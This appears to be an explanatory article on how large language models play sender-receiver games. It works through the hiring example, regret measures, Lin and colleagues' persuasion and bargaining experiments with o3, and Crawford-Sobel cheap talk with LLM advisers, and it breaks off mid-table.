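# Large language models in sender–receiver games: best responses and consistency across repeated runs

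## The games and what it means to best-respond

A sender–receiver game is a model from game theory in which one player has information and another makes a decision. The sender knows a fact about the world, or will learn it, and sends a message about it. The receiver sees the message but not the fact, and picks an action that determines what both players earn. Economists have used these games to study advertising, lobbying, court cases and school grading, where the informed party wants to influence the other's decision.

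Researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as players in these games. One reason is that people increasingly give LLMs strategic work such as negotiation, where nobody has all the relevant information, as Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) point out in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. Another is that the games are small enough to solve by hand from the payoffs, so researchers can compare a model's move with the exact best choice. However, "best" has several meanings, and experiments often shift from one to another.

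Every game here has a state, a prior, a message, an action and payoffs. The state is the fact that matters, such as whether a student is excellent or weak. The prior is the probability the receiver assigns to each state before seeing a message. The sender sends a message, the receiver chooses an action, and each player gets a numerical payoff that depends on the state and the action but not directly on the message. Both players know the prior and the payoffs.

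After seeing the message, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. The posterior probability of a state is the probability that the state and the message occur together, divided by the total probability of the message. To calculate this, the receiver needs to know the probability that the sender sends each message in each state. A rule that sets these probabilities is called a signalling scheme, and the main difference between the games is whether the receiver sees it.

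### Who knows what, and who can commit

In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver sees the rule that generates the sender's signal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the game with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), and the law requires a full report of the outcome. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With no information, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation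 to win convictions.

This works because of commitment, which means that the sender announces a rule in advance and is bound to follow it. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) breaks commitment into three parts. The sender settles on a signalling scheme before the game starts, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then draws messages from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this strong assumption with cases such as a school that fixes a coarse grading policy, or a clinical trial that researchers must register before they enrol the first patient. *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (Dughmi, 2017) adds that an automated sender can publish its source code, and receivers can audit its messages over time.

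Without commitment, the game becomes cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982. The sender learns the state and can then send any message. The receiver never sees a signalling scheme, so it has to form a belief about how this sender behaves. Babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver acts on the prior, is always a possible outcome.

In verifiable disclosure games, the sender also lacks commitment but cannot lie. The sender can either prove the state or stay silent. A receiver who knows that proof was available will interpret silence as bad news, which makes silence less useful to the sender.

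Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, created cheap talk, disclosure and full commitment within one laboratory game. They varied the probability that the message came from the sender's announced rule rather than a later private revision, and whether the sender could misreport the state or only conceal it. The 2019 working paper describes an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball, and the sender earns $2 whenever the guess is red. With the prior and payoffs held fixed, theory predicts that the sender conveys no information under cheap talk, full information under disclosure and partial information under full commitment. The 384 student participants changed their behaviour in the predicted directions, though many changed it less than predicted.

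A bargaining game instead needs a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, the other accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If the players are dividing 100 coins and care only about coins, the responder should accept a single coin, so the proposer keeps 99. In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, each rejection passes the turn to the other player and multiplies the prize by a discount factor δ. Two equally patient players agree at once, and the first proposer takes 1/(1+δ) of the prize, which is about 53 percent when δ is 0.9 and falls towards half as the players become more patient. Bargaining involves private information when a buyer or seller hides a reservation price, the worst price that side would accept.

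| Game | What the receiver or responder cannot see | Who can commit | Limits on messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | The state | The sender, to a signalling scheme | None beyond the announced scheme |
| Cheap talk | The state and the scheme | Nobody | None |
| Verifiable disclosure | The state, unless the sender proves it | Nobody | Conceal, but never misreport |
| Bargaining | Nothing in the textbook versions; the other side's reservation price in trade | The proposer, in an ultimatum game | Offers, which bind once accepted |

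### The hiring game

Nearly everything that follows can be explained with one small example, which Dughmi adapted from the prosecutor-and-judge example. Lin and colleagues included it among 87 settings for testing LLMs, and *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) uses the same game with the same numbers to test learning agents.

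A professor writes recommendations for students whom an employer may hire. One third of the students are excellent and two thirds are weak. The professor gains 1 for every student hired, whatever the quality. The employer gains 1 for hiring an excellent student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and gets 0 for not hiring. Based on the prior alone, hiring a student has an expected payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 for the employer, who would therefore hire nobody.

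The professor commits to a scheme in which excellent students always get a recommendation, because the two players agree about them, and weak students get one with probability η. The professor is honest when η = 0 and babbling when η = 1, since every student then gets the same letter.

Suppose a recommendation arrives. The chance that a student is excellent and recommended is 1/3. The chance that a student is weak and recommended is 2η/3. The posterior probability that a recommended student is excellent is therefore

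(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2η/3) = 1/(1 + 2η).

The employer's expected payoff from hiring a recommended student is the probability that the student is strong minus the probability that the student is weak, or (1 − 2η)/(1 + 2η). This is at least zero exactly when η ≤ 1/2, so the employer hires recommended students in that case. A student without a recommendation is certainly weak, so the employer rejects them.

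The professor recommends a student with probability (1 + 2η)/3, which is also the professor's expected payoff if the employer follows the recommendations. Multiplying this probability by the employer's gain per recommendation gives the employer's expected payoff, (1 − 2η)/3.

| η | Posterior "excellent" after a recommendation | Employer's payoff from following recommendations | Employer's best response | Professor's payoff against it |
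|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | Hire | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.133 | Hire | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Hire or refuse | 0.667 or 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.455 | −0.067 | Refuse | 0 |

At η = 0.6, the professor would receive 0.733 if the employer kept hiring, but an employer who calculates its expected payoff stops hiring. The professor's best scheme is η = 1/2, which gives the professor 2/3.

No other scheme beats that. The posterior can vary by message, but its average must equal the prior, here 1/3. Each hire requires a posterior of at least 1/2, so the probability of a hire multiplied by 1/2 cannot exceed 1/3, which means the probability cannot exceed 2/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender's gain with commitment is an upper bound on its gain in any other communication game. In the hiring game without commitment, the professor gets 1/3 with verifiable proof of quality and nothing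 with cheap talk.

At the optimum, where η is exactly 1/2, a recommended student is as likely to be weak as excellent, so hiring and refusing both pay the employer 0. Both are best responses, as is any randomization between them, so the professor's payoff can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 even when the employer plays optimally. Kamenica and Gentzkow resolve this by assuming that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Dughmi instead has the adviser recommend weak students with probability "just under 0.5", which makes hiring slightly better than refusing. If the employer refuses whenever indifferent, the professor has no best scheme, because any η below 1/2 can be improved by moving it closer to 1/2.

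Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, use the same numbers in an example about apples. The buyer buys when the seller calls bad apples "probably good" 49.9 percent of the time. But if the seller's randomising device slips to 50.1 percent, or the buyer puts the share of good apples at 0.32 instead of 1/3, or values a good apple at 0.98 instead of 1, the buyer never buys. An experimenter who marks every refusal near η = 1/2 as irrational will therefore count some rational refusals as errors.

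### Four yardsticks

A best response is a choice that gives the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. Most of the difficulty is in specifying that strategy.

One can define a best response against the strategy the opponent actually uses. This measures the player's overall performance, which depends on predicting the opponent's strategy, doing the arithmetic correctly, and luck.

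One can instead judge the player's action against the strategy it believes its opponent uses. This measures whether the player acts sensibly on its belief, separately from whether the belief is correct. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a judge extracts the model's stated belief about its opponent, and a program computes the payoff of every available action against that belief. The model passes if no other action has a higher payoff. If the model gave several possibilities ("probably A, perhaps B"), its likelihood phrases become weights, and its action must maximise the weighted sum of payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate the gap between observations and beliefs from the gap between beliefs and actions.

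An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. An equilibrium strategy is therefore a best response to an opponent who plays their part of the same equilibrium, but it may be a poor response to any other opponent.

Finally, a strategy can be the best one to commit to when the player moves first, in public, and expects the other side to respond. The professor's η = 1/2 is optimal in this sense, and when the rules include commitment it is also part of an equilibrium (if ties are broken in the professor's favor). Without commitment, it is no longer part of an equilibrium, because a professor with a weak student would always recommend that student to an employer who trusts recommendations.

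Regret puts a number on the distance from a best response. It is the expected payoff that a player loses by making a given choice instead of the best one:

regret = (highest payoff available against the opponent's strategy) − (payoff of the choice made).

An employer who refuses a recommended student when η = 0.3 has a regret of 0.133, averaged over all students. Following recommendations at η = 0.6 gives a regret of 0.067. At η = 0.5 either choice has a regret of zero, so indifference needs no special rule. Refusing at η = 0.499 is technically an error, but its regret is only 0.0007 because the two choices are nearly equal. Yang and Zhang allow for such small errors in their theory by letting the receiver choose any action whose payoff is within a margin δ of the best.

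Against an employer who hires whenever the posterior is at least 1/2, a professor who chooses η = 0.3 instead of 0.5 loses 0.133, while one who chooses 0.6 loses the entire 0.667. The distance between a model's η and the textbook 0.5 is therefore a poor measure of regret, because a model that chooses a value slightly too low does better than one whose value is too high by the same amount.

An employer's choice can be a best response to its belief about the professor but not to the professor's actual strategy, or the reverse. Suppose the professor cannot commit, and the employer believes η is 0.3 when it is really 0.6. The employer hires, which is a best response to its belief but has a regret of 0.067 against the real professor. If the employer instead believes η is 0.6 and hires when it is really 0.3, it has no regret against the real professor. But hiring is not a best response to the employer's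 own belief, and it will be a mistake whenever that belief is correct.

In Bayesian persuasion the professor announces η, so this kind of mismatch can't arise if the employer takes in the announcement. Any remaining error is in the updating or the choice. Persuasion therefore tests calculation more cleanly than cheap talk, which is better for testing how well a player infers the other player's strategy.

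Equilibrium play can also reduce a player's payoff. In the cheap-talk version, an employer who ignores every letter is playing an equilibrium strategy, but against an honest professor that employer gives up 1/3 on average, which is all there was to win. Honest senders are plausible, at least among people. Fréchette and colleagues, reviewing earlier laboratory work on cheap talk, report that human senders reveal more than equilibrium predicts and that receivers trust them too much.

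Suppose a professor commits to η = 1/2, the best commitment against a rational employer, but meets a credulous one, who gives messages more weight than the sender's incentives justify. This employer hires every student the professor recommends. The professor earns 0.667 but would earn 1 by recommending everybody, so the regret against this employer is 0.333.

The employer can gain from commitment as well. Lin and colleagues describe a receiver who announces a condition before the sender chooses, for instance that it will follow recommendations only if its own expected payoff is at least as large as the sender's. In the hiring game only η = 0 meets that condition, so the professor's best reply is full honesty, and the employer ends up with 1/3 instead of 0. For the threat to be credible, an employer faced with η = 0.3 must refuse to follow the recommendations and give up the 0.133 it would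 have expected that round. Whether this refusal is a mistake depends on whether the rules let the employer announce a condition beforehand and whether the two will meet again.

### How a language model plays

An LLM plays these games through text. The experimenter writes a prompt that states the rules, the payoffs and the model's role, and a program extracts a move from the model's reply and computes the payoffs. In the simplest set-up of Sobotka and colleagues, the prompt contains a payoff table for two actions, A and B, followed by a list of both players' earlier moves, and the model must answer with a single letter.

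Lin and colleagues' prompt tells the model that it is a self-interested, rational player who always takes the higher expected payoff, however small the improvement. It gives the prior of 1/3, the payoffs and the expected-payoff formulas, and requires a reply in JSON, a format that programs can read, with a short analysis and a pair of numbers. In one logged run, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 played the sender and committed to η = 0.499. A second instance of o3, as receiver, calculated that following the recommendations would earn it about 0.00067, and followed them. The sender's written analysis had put that figure at about 0.0013, twice the correct value, but the chosen scheme was fine. A program that reads only the pair of numbers would not detect the error, which is one reason to be careful about inferring good reasoning from a good move.

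The wording of the prompt also affects what a result means. When the prompt describes the model as rational and selfish and includes the formulas, the result shows whether the model can calculate, but not how it would act without those instructions.

LLMs usually generate text by sampling, so the same prompt can produce different moves. Experimenters therefore run the same game many times, each from a fresh start; Lin and colleagues ran each setting 12 times. Run-to-run variance is the spread of choices or payoffs across these runs. It differs from variation between rounds of a single game, where the model is given the history and may have good reason to change its move. In the hiring game, even a small spread can matter a great deal. If a model's η varies between 0.49 and 0.51, a best-responding employer hires two thirds of the students in some runs and nobody in others.

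## Senders who commit to a signalling scheme

A professor who can commit should recommend weak students just under half the time, and has to work out the exact rate from the employer's payoffs. Lin and colleagues' *Information Bargaining*, from June 2025, put five LLMs in the professor's position. The paper mainly argues that persuasion is a kind of bargaining, and it uses the models to test that argument. Its results are better evidence about the models' arithmetic than about the argument.

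### Eighty-seven settings, five models

Of the 87 settings, 72 are bargaining games and 15 are persuasion games. The persuasion settings all use the prior and payoffs of the hiring game, and are presented as pure mathematics, as a professor grading students, or as a seller with products of uncertain quality. The bargaining settings are presented as pure mathematics, as two players splitting coins, or as a deal between a buyer and a seller.

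In half of the bargaining settings, called "unbounded", the players divide a total of 1 however they like. In the other half, called "bounded", they divide a total of 2/3, and the proposer cannot take less than 1/3. The proposer picks a number x between 0 and 1/2, receives (1 + 2x)/3 and leaves (1 − 2x)/3 for the other side. These are the professor's and the employer's payoffs from a scheme with η = x, so a bounded bargaining game is the hiring game without the students.

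Lin and colleagues also varied the timing. Some games end after one proposal, while others continue after a refusal, either with the same proposer or with the two players taking turns. In some settings a coin flip picks the first proposer. The same model played both sides, and each setting ran 12 times. Model fees totalled $269.

Theory supplies a payoff for the proposer in 62 settings. Only six of those are persuasion games, so the headline result is mostly about bargaining:

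| Model | Type | Correlation with theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.85 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.89 |

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Lin and colleagues kept the two reasoning models for the rest of the study and dropped the three chat models. All five date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and we can't tell from the results how later models would play.

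The correlation measures how closely the model's average payoff rises and falls with the proposer's theoretical payoff across settings. o3's published averages reproduce the 0.89. The correlation can be high even if the payoffs differ. For example, a proposer who earned exactly half the theoretical payoff in every setting would have a correlation of 1.

Much of the variation is also easy to match. In 24 settings the theoretical payoff is 1, and in another 30 it is 2/3, which are the totals at stake in the two versions of the game. A proposer that always demanded everything, facing a responder that always agreed, would score 0.73. The chat models scored well below this crude rule, while the two reasoning models beat it, though by less than one might expect from a figure like 0.89.

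o3 was flawless in the simplest cases. In the 16 one-shot bargaining settings where the players would never meet again, its proposers took the whole prize in every run and its responders accepted. When the prompt said that the players might meet again in the same roles, they agreed in only 58 to 92 percent of runs. Lin and colleagues' theory says that this extra sentence should change nothing, and they scored every refusal as a departure from the solution. (A refusal can make sense as a threat if the players really will meet again.)

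### How o3 arrived at 0.499

Lin and colleagues printed the full run that produced η = 0.499, in which the game was presented as pure mathematics. In the prompt, x₁ is the probability of a recommendation in the bad state (η in the hiring game), and x₂ is the probability in the good state.

o3, as sender, began from the receiver's side. It noted that the receiver acts only when the posterior on the good state is at least 0.5. After a recommendation, that posterior is

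x₂ / (2x₁ + x₂),

where the 2 appears because the bad state is twice as likely as the good one. Requiring this to be at least 1/2 gives x₂ ≥ 2x₁. o3 then wanted recommendations to be as frequent as possible, so it set x₂ = 1, which allows x₁ to go up to 1/2, and stopped just short at 0.499. Its expected payoff is (2/3)(0.499) + 1/3 = 0.666, against an upper limit of 0.6667. As a one-shot commitment, the choice has a regret of 0.00067.

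One step in the middle is muddled. o3 also wrote down the condition for the receiver not to act when there is no recommendation, 2x₁ − x₂ < 1, and remarked that the two conditions "cannot hold simultaneously with strict equality". This is true but irrelevant, since any scheme that meets the first condition also meets the second. The argument requires the fact that no scheme can make the receiver act after both signals, because the posteriors must average to the prior of 1/3. o3 reached the right scheme without stating this.

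o3 was sensible to stop at 0.499, giving up 0.00067 of the professor's expected payoff to avoid relying on an indifferent employer to hire. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. When they draw both players' payoffs at random from continuous distributions, the optimal commitment is, with probability one, either a single action or an unstable mixture. The professor's η = 1/2 is unstable in the same way, since an indifferent employer may hire nobody.

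In three of the six persuasion settings with a known solution, the sender always made the proposal and the players interacted only once. The sender's theoretical payoff in these settings is 0.667, and o3's senders averaged 0.61, 0.55 and 0.55. The receiver refused in one run of the first setting and two runs of each of the others, which left the sender with nothing. In the other runs, the sender earned close to 0.667. So o3's senders proposed schemes close to the limit of what a receiver should accept, and their averages fell short because receivers refused some of them. Whether those refusals were mistakes depends on the exact η, because the receiver loses nothing by refusing at η = 1/2.

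### The advantage of proposing first

Lin and colleagues argue that economists have conflated two reasons why a committed sender does so well: the sender knows the state, and the sender speaks first.

The argument starts from the observation that once the professor has a scheme and the employer has a rule for responding to it, both can calculate their average payoffs without meeting any students. The real game is therefore settling on that pair of rules, which the players afterwards only carry out. In standard persuasion, the professor proposes a scheme and the employer either follows its recommendations or ignores them, in which case both get nothing. The employer is thus in the same position as the responder in an ultimatum game.

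If the employer instead announces a condition before the professor chooses a scheme, the employer has the stronger position. In the experiments, a receiver who moves first names a scheme and promises to follow the recommendations under any scheme that gives it at least as high a payoff. The employer would name η = 0, and the professor's best reply is to be fully honest.

In the hiring game, each side gains 1/3 by proposing rather than responding. The professor gets 2/3 as proposer and 1/3 as responder, and the employer gets 1/3 as proposer and 0 as responder. Even an employer with all the bargaining power can do no better than an equal split, because every hire benefits the professor and only some benefit the employer.

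Removing the order altogether gives another possible answer. Lin and colleagues imagine both players declaring their rules at the same time and revising them until neither wants to change, and they call the resting point a joint commitment. To choose among such points they suggest standard bargaining solutions, such as John Nash's, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over no agreement. In the hiring game that product is

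(1 + 2η)/3 × (1 − 2η)/3 = (1 − 4η²)/9,

which is largest at η = 0. By Nash's standard, then, the fair outcome is an honest professor.

A receiver can benefit from moving first in other games too. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) analyses a receiver who faces several senders, each of high or low quality, and commits in advance to a policy for choosing among them. If the policy is to pick at random among the senders shown to be high quality and never pick a low-quality one, truthful signalling is an equilibrium and the receiver gets the highest possible payoff in every state.

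### Taking turns

If proposing is worth so much, the natural next case is one where the players take turns. One line of algebra explains the first proposer's share of 1/(1 + δ) in Rubinstein's alternating-offers game with equally patient players. Let v be the share that a proposer can expect to keep. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, if there is one. With a probability δ that the game continues, refusing is therefore worth δv. The current proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest, so

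v = 1 − δv, which gives v = 1/(1 + δ).

With unequal patience, the first proposer's share becomes (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the responder's. The more patient player does better.

Lin and colleagues' games have a 10 percent chance of stopping after each round, so δ = 0.9 and v = 0.526. In a bounded game the total is 2/3, so the first proposer should get 0.351 and the responder 0.316. The paper gives the solution as 1/3, which is exact only for players who are certain that the game will continue.

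The persuasion version needs a small correction, because the employer can never get more than 1/3. Refusing is worth 0.3 to the employer, who then has a 0.9 chance of proposing next and demanding full honesty (η = 0). A professor who proposes first must therefore offer the employer 0.3, which means setting η = 0.05 and keeping 0.367. An employer who proposes first asks for η = 0 and gets 1/3. The professor agrees, since refusing would be worth only 0.9 × 0.367 = 0.33. If a coin flip decides who starts, the first proposer averages 0.35 here too.

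| Alternating-offer settings | Total | Listed or hypothesised payoff | Rubinstein at δ = 0.9 | o3's average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, bounded | 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.351 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.35, 0.26 |
| Bargaining, unbounded | 1 | 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.40, 0.38 |
| Persuasion | 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.367 if the sender starts, 0.333 if the receiver starts | 0.49, 0.47, 0.36 |

In the bounded bargaining games, o3 did very well. The proposer's average share was 0.35 in two settings, which is closer to the exact answer than the paper's listed value. In another setting the average was 0.26 because three of the 12 runs ended without a deal; the remaining nine averaged about 0.35. Lin and colleagues attribute an average of 0.40 to two runs in which the proposer took about 0.66, while the other ten ended near a third.

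In the unbounded bargaining games, o3's proposers kept only 37 to 40 percent on average, while the listed solution is a half. The game's rules may explain the gap. Lin and colleagues say that the random stopping time prevents players from predicting when the game will end, yet the one prompt they print, which is for persuasion, also sets a definite end at step 10. If the bargaining prompts included the same limit, players could reason backwards from the tenth offer. The last proposer takes everything, the one before must leave 0.9 and keeps 0.1, the one before that keeps 0.91, and so on back to the first, who keeps 0.343. o3's averages lie between 0.343 and Rubinstein's answer for a game without a known last round, and are mostly nearer to 0.343. Some of the worst mismatches in the study could therefore have arisen because o3 accounted for the limit and the answer key did not.

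o3's departures from the solution are harder to justify in the persuasion games. Under these rules neither player should get more than 0.367 as first proposer, but o3 averaged 0.49 in the abstract version and 0.47 in the grading version. Its average was close to the solution only in the version with products for sale, at 0.36.

The printed run, from an alternating-offer setting, shows one way this happened. o3's 0.499 is the right answer for a professor who makes the only offer, but in this game the receiver could have refused and would probably have made the next offer. The receiver calculated that accepting would earn it 0.00067, compared that with its other possible responses in the same round, and accepted. Refusing was worth about 0.3 in equilibrium. Both instances of o3 solved the textbook problem correctly but overlooked the alternating offers that Lin and colleagues had added. Neither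 player mentions in its written analysis that a refusal would let the other side propose, although the prompt describes this at length.

### Using a model to solve a game

Most earlier work on LLMs in bargaining studied how the models behave. Lin and colleagues instead wanted an "equilibrium solver" for repeated persuasion, where theorists have no agreed solution. Computing the best scheme against a far-sighted receiver can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The researchers planned to validate the models on games with known answers and then apply them to repeated persuasion. They predicted that it would follow the pattern of repeated bargaining, in which the proposer takes nearly everything if the same player always proposes, and the split is equal if the players take turns. Across the persuasion settings that test this prediction, o3's payoffs correlated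 with the predicted payoffs at 0.94 and DeepSeek-R1's at 0.93, which the paper presents as support for the bargaining view.

The plan is reasonable in outline, since people trust numerical software on new problems because it handled old ones correctly. Telling the model to be rational is acceptable if the aim is to compute an equilibrium. The formulas in the prompt did not contain the answer, because o3 still had to apply Bayes' rule and find the maximum. But the prompt also described the receiver's two main options, ignoring the signals or updating on them and responding optimally, so the sender hardly had to work out for itself how a rational receiver would think.

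Selecting the models creates a different problem. The 62 validation settings include repeated bargaining games with the same payoffs as the persuasion games and the same two outcomes, a proposer who takes everything and an equal split. A model could pass only by largely reproducing that pattern. Lin and colleagues then had the selected models play a persuasion game whose prompt lays out the same alternating procedure, and found the same pattern. This shows that the models reproduce the pattern when a familiar structure is worded differently. It is weak evidence that bargaining is the correct way to understand persuasion, and no evidence that real employers would bargain. Lin and colleagues predict that real receivers will bargain once they know what the sender stands to gain, but an experiment with two copies of o3 instructed to be selfish cannot test that.

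The correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 also come from six settings. In three of them the players take turns and the predicted payoff is 1/3, while in the other three the same player always proposes and the predicted payoff is 2/3. With only two predicted values, a high correlation shows little more than that one group of averages was lower than the other. o3's averages were 0.49, 0.47 and 0.36 in the first group and 0.66, 0.64 and 0.66 in the second. The first group's averages were lower, as predicted, but two of the three were closer to 1/2 than to 1/3.

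Turn-taking may not have caused the gap. In the three turn-taking settings, a coin flip picked the first proposer, whereas in the other three the sender always proposed. When the receiver wins the flip and the sender accepts the offer, the proposer's payoff cannot exceed 1/3. A group that contains such runs will have a lower average even if nobody bargains.

The study contains a useful comparison for this. Six of the one-shot persuasion settings had the coin flip but no second round, and o3's proposers averaged 0.45 across them, against 0.44 with alternating offers. In three of the six, the players might meet again with their roles swapped. The other three kept the roles fixed for any later meeting, and their average was still only 0.48. Most of the drop from about 0.65 therefore appears without any alternating offers. (The answer key lists 2/3 for the three fixed-role settings, which is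 out of reach whenever the receiver proposes.)

These numbers support the claim that proposing first matters. Senders earned close to the maximum when they always made the offer, and the proposer's average fell when receivers sometimes got to make it. The stronger claim, that taking turns leads to fair persuasion, rests mainly on results from the setting with products for sale. The game is small enough to solve exactly in a few lines, without a solver, and the equilibrium confirms that turn-taking should produce a nearly equal split. o3's play matches that prediction less closely than the correlation implies.

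### Choosing a probability and carrying it out

Few experiments ask an LLM for a numerical signalling scheme, so there are few results to compare with the regret of 0.00067 in o3's printed run. Other studies start from the same theory but have the sender write text. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), for example, builds its benchmark on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model and applies it to changing opinions. A written argument has no η, so there is no exact best scheme to compare it with.

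An experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, in which students played for real money, offers a rough comparison. "Commitment blindness", as they call it, led some senders to communicate too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not. Nobody can verify the letters in the hiring game, so the matching mistake would be to communicate too little, with an η above 1/2. o3 showed no sign of this in the printed run, but its prompt spelled out the expected-payoff formulas, and the students had no such prompt.

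Lin and colleagues also did not require their models to carry out the signalling scheme, as any committed sender would have to in practice. o3 wrote down 0.499, and a program drew the signals. A professor without such a program has to recommend weak students at the promised rate, one letter at a time.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) tests the two skills separately in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Each player has to randomise, and the payoffs are uneven, so the equilibrium probabilities are not fifty-fifty. As in the hiring game, a player's correct probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs. The models instead shifted their choices in response to their own payoffs, as human players had done in an earlier study. In a separate task with prescribed probabilities, no tested model reliably produced them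 without a randomisation tool.

This matters when a sender's scheme is close to the limit of what the receiver will tolerate. A professor who announces η = 0.499 and overshoots slightly loses everything once the employer notices, like the apple seller whose randomising device exceeds 50 percent. Announcing η = 0.45 instead would lower the professor's expected payoff by only 0.033 and leave room for error. A sender that knows it randomises badly should therefore choose a lower η than o3 did, although this caution would count as a mistake in a test that scores only the announced number.

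An external random-number generator could solve the drawing problem, but the receiver would still need to verify that the sender uses it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that LLM advisers usually communicate after they have seen the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that an outsider has verified. It therefore uses cheap talk, not Bayesian persuasion, as its benchmark for deployed advice.

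## Senders who cannot commit

A professor who cannot commit gets nobody hired, because the employer knows that the professor would recommend every student. Many advisers have interests closer to those of the people they advise. A financial adviser might want a client to take somewhat more risk than suits the client, but not to gamble everything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such an adviser can communicate using words alone. The adviser can convey some information but not all of it, and the result is precise enough to compare with what an LLM says.

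### Why only intervals survive

In the standard version, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver picks an action a, also between 0 and 1. The receiver loses (a − ω)² and therefore wants the action to equal the state. The sender loses (a − ω − b)² and wants the action to be higher than the state by b, the sender's bias. Both players know b.

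Suppose the sender names the exact state and the receiver believes it. If the sender's bias b is 0.12, a sender who sees 0.50 does better by saying 0.62. A receiver who expects this subtracts 0.12, which gives the sender a reason to say 0.74, and so on. There is therefore no equilibrium in which the sender reveals the exact state.

Vaguer messages can convey information in equilibrium. Of any two actions that the receiver might choose in equilibrium, the sender prefers whichever is closer to ω + b, so the sender is indifferent between them at one state. The sender prefers the higher action in every state above that one and the lower action in every state below it. The states that lead to a given action therefore form an unbroken interval, and a message can convey only which interval contains the state.

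A receiver who knows only the interval does best to choose its midpoint. Let t be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, with length ℓ₁ below and ℓ₂ above. The midpoints are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2. A sender who sees exactly t must be indifferent between them, so t + b has to lie halfway:

t + b = t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4, which gives ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The extra length removes the sender's temptation to claim a higher interval than the true one, because the false claim would push the action too high even for the sender.

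The lengths must add up to 1. The steps of 4b alone take up 2bN(N − 1) when there are N intervals, so N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals and a bias of 0.12 allows two. From 0.25 upwards only babbling is left. Any smaller number of intervals is an equilibrium too, so researchers usually take the most informative one as their benchmark. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

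With b = 0.12, the two intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver chooses 0.13 after a "low" message and 0.63 after a "high" one. A sender who sees 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, halfway between the receiver's two actions.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12. Weighting each interval by its probability, which is also ℓ, gives the receiver's expected loss:

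(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.0352.

The sender loses this amount plus b², or 0.0496 in total. If the sender revealed everything and the receiver acted on it, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender would lose only b² = 0.0144.

Both players would therefore prefer full honesty to the equilibrium. A sender who could commit would choose full honesty, whereas the professor's best commitment was to recommend half of the weak students. Without commitment, full honesty is not an equilibrium, because a sender whom the receiver trusts gains by reporting a number higher than the true one.

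### What eight models said

*Truthful AI Advisors*, from June 2026, tests LLMs as senders. The researchers registered a plan to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Every model received the same 200 randomly drawn states for each bias and each wording of the prompt. The study collected 39,569 messages, including the controls.

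The prompts gave the state, the bias and the sender's payoff formula, and asked for one short message without an explanation. One wording was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third said that accurate and honest communication was important.

In place of an actual receiver, a program estimated how a well-informed receiver would act by fitting a regression that predicts the state from the message. The researchers then calculated how much the message reduces uncertainty about the state (mutual information). They divided the states into 20 equal bins and scaled the measure so that babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1.

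| Bias b | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Sender's loss in equilibrium | Models' median loss | Loss under full revelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
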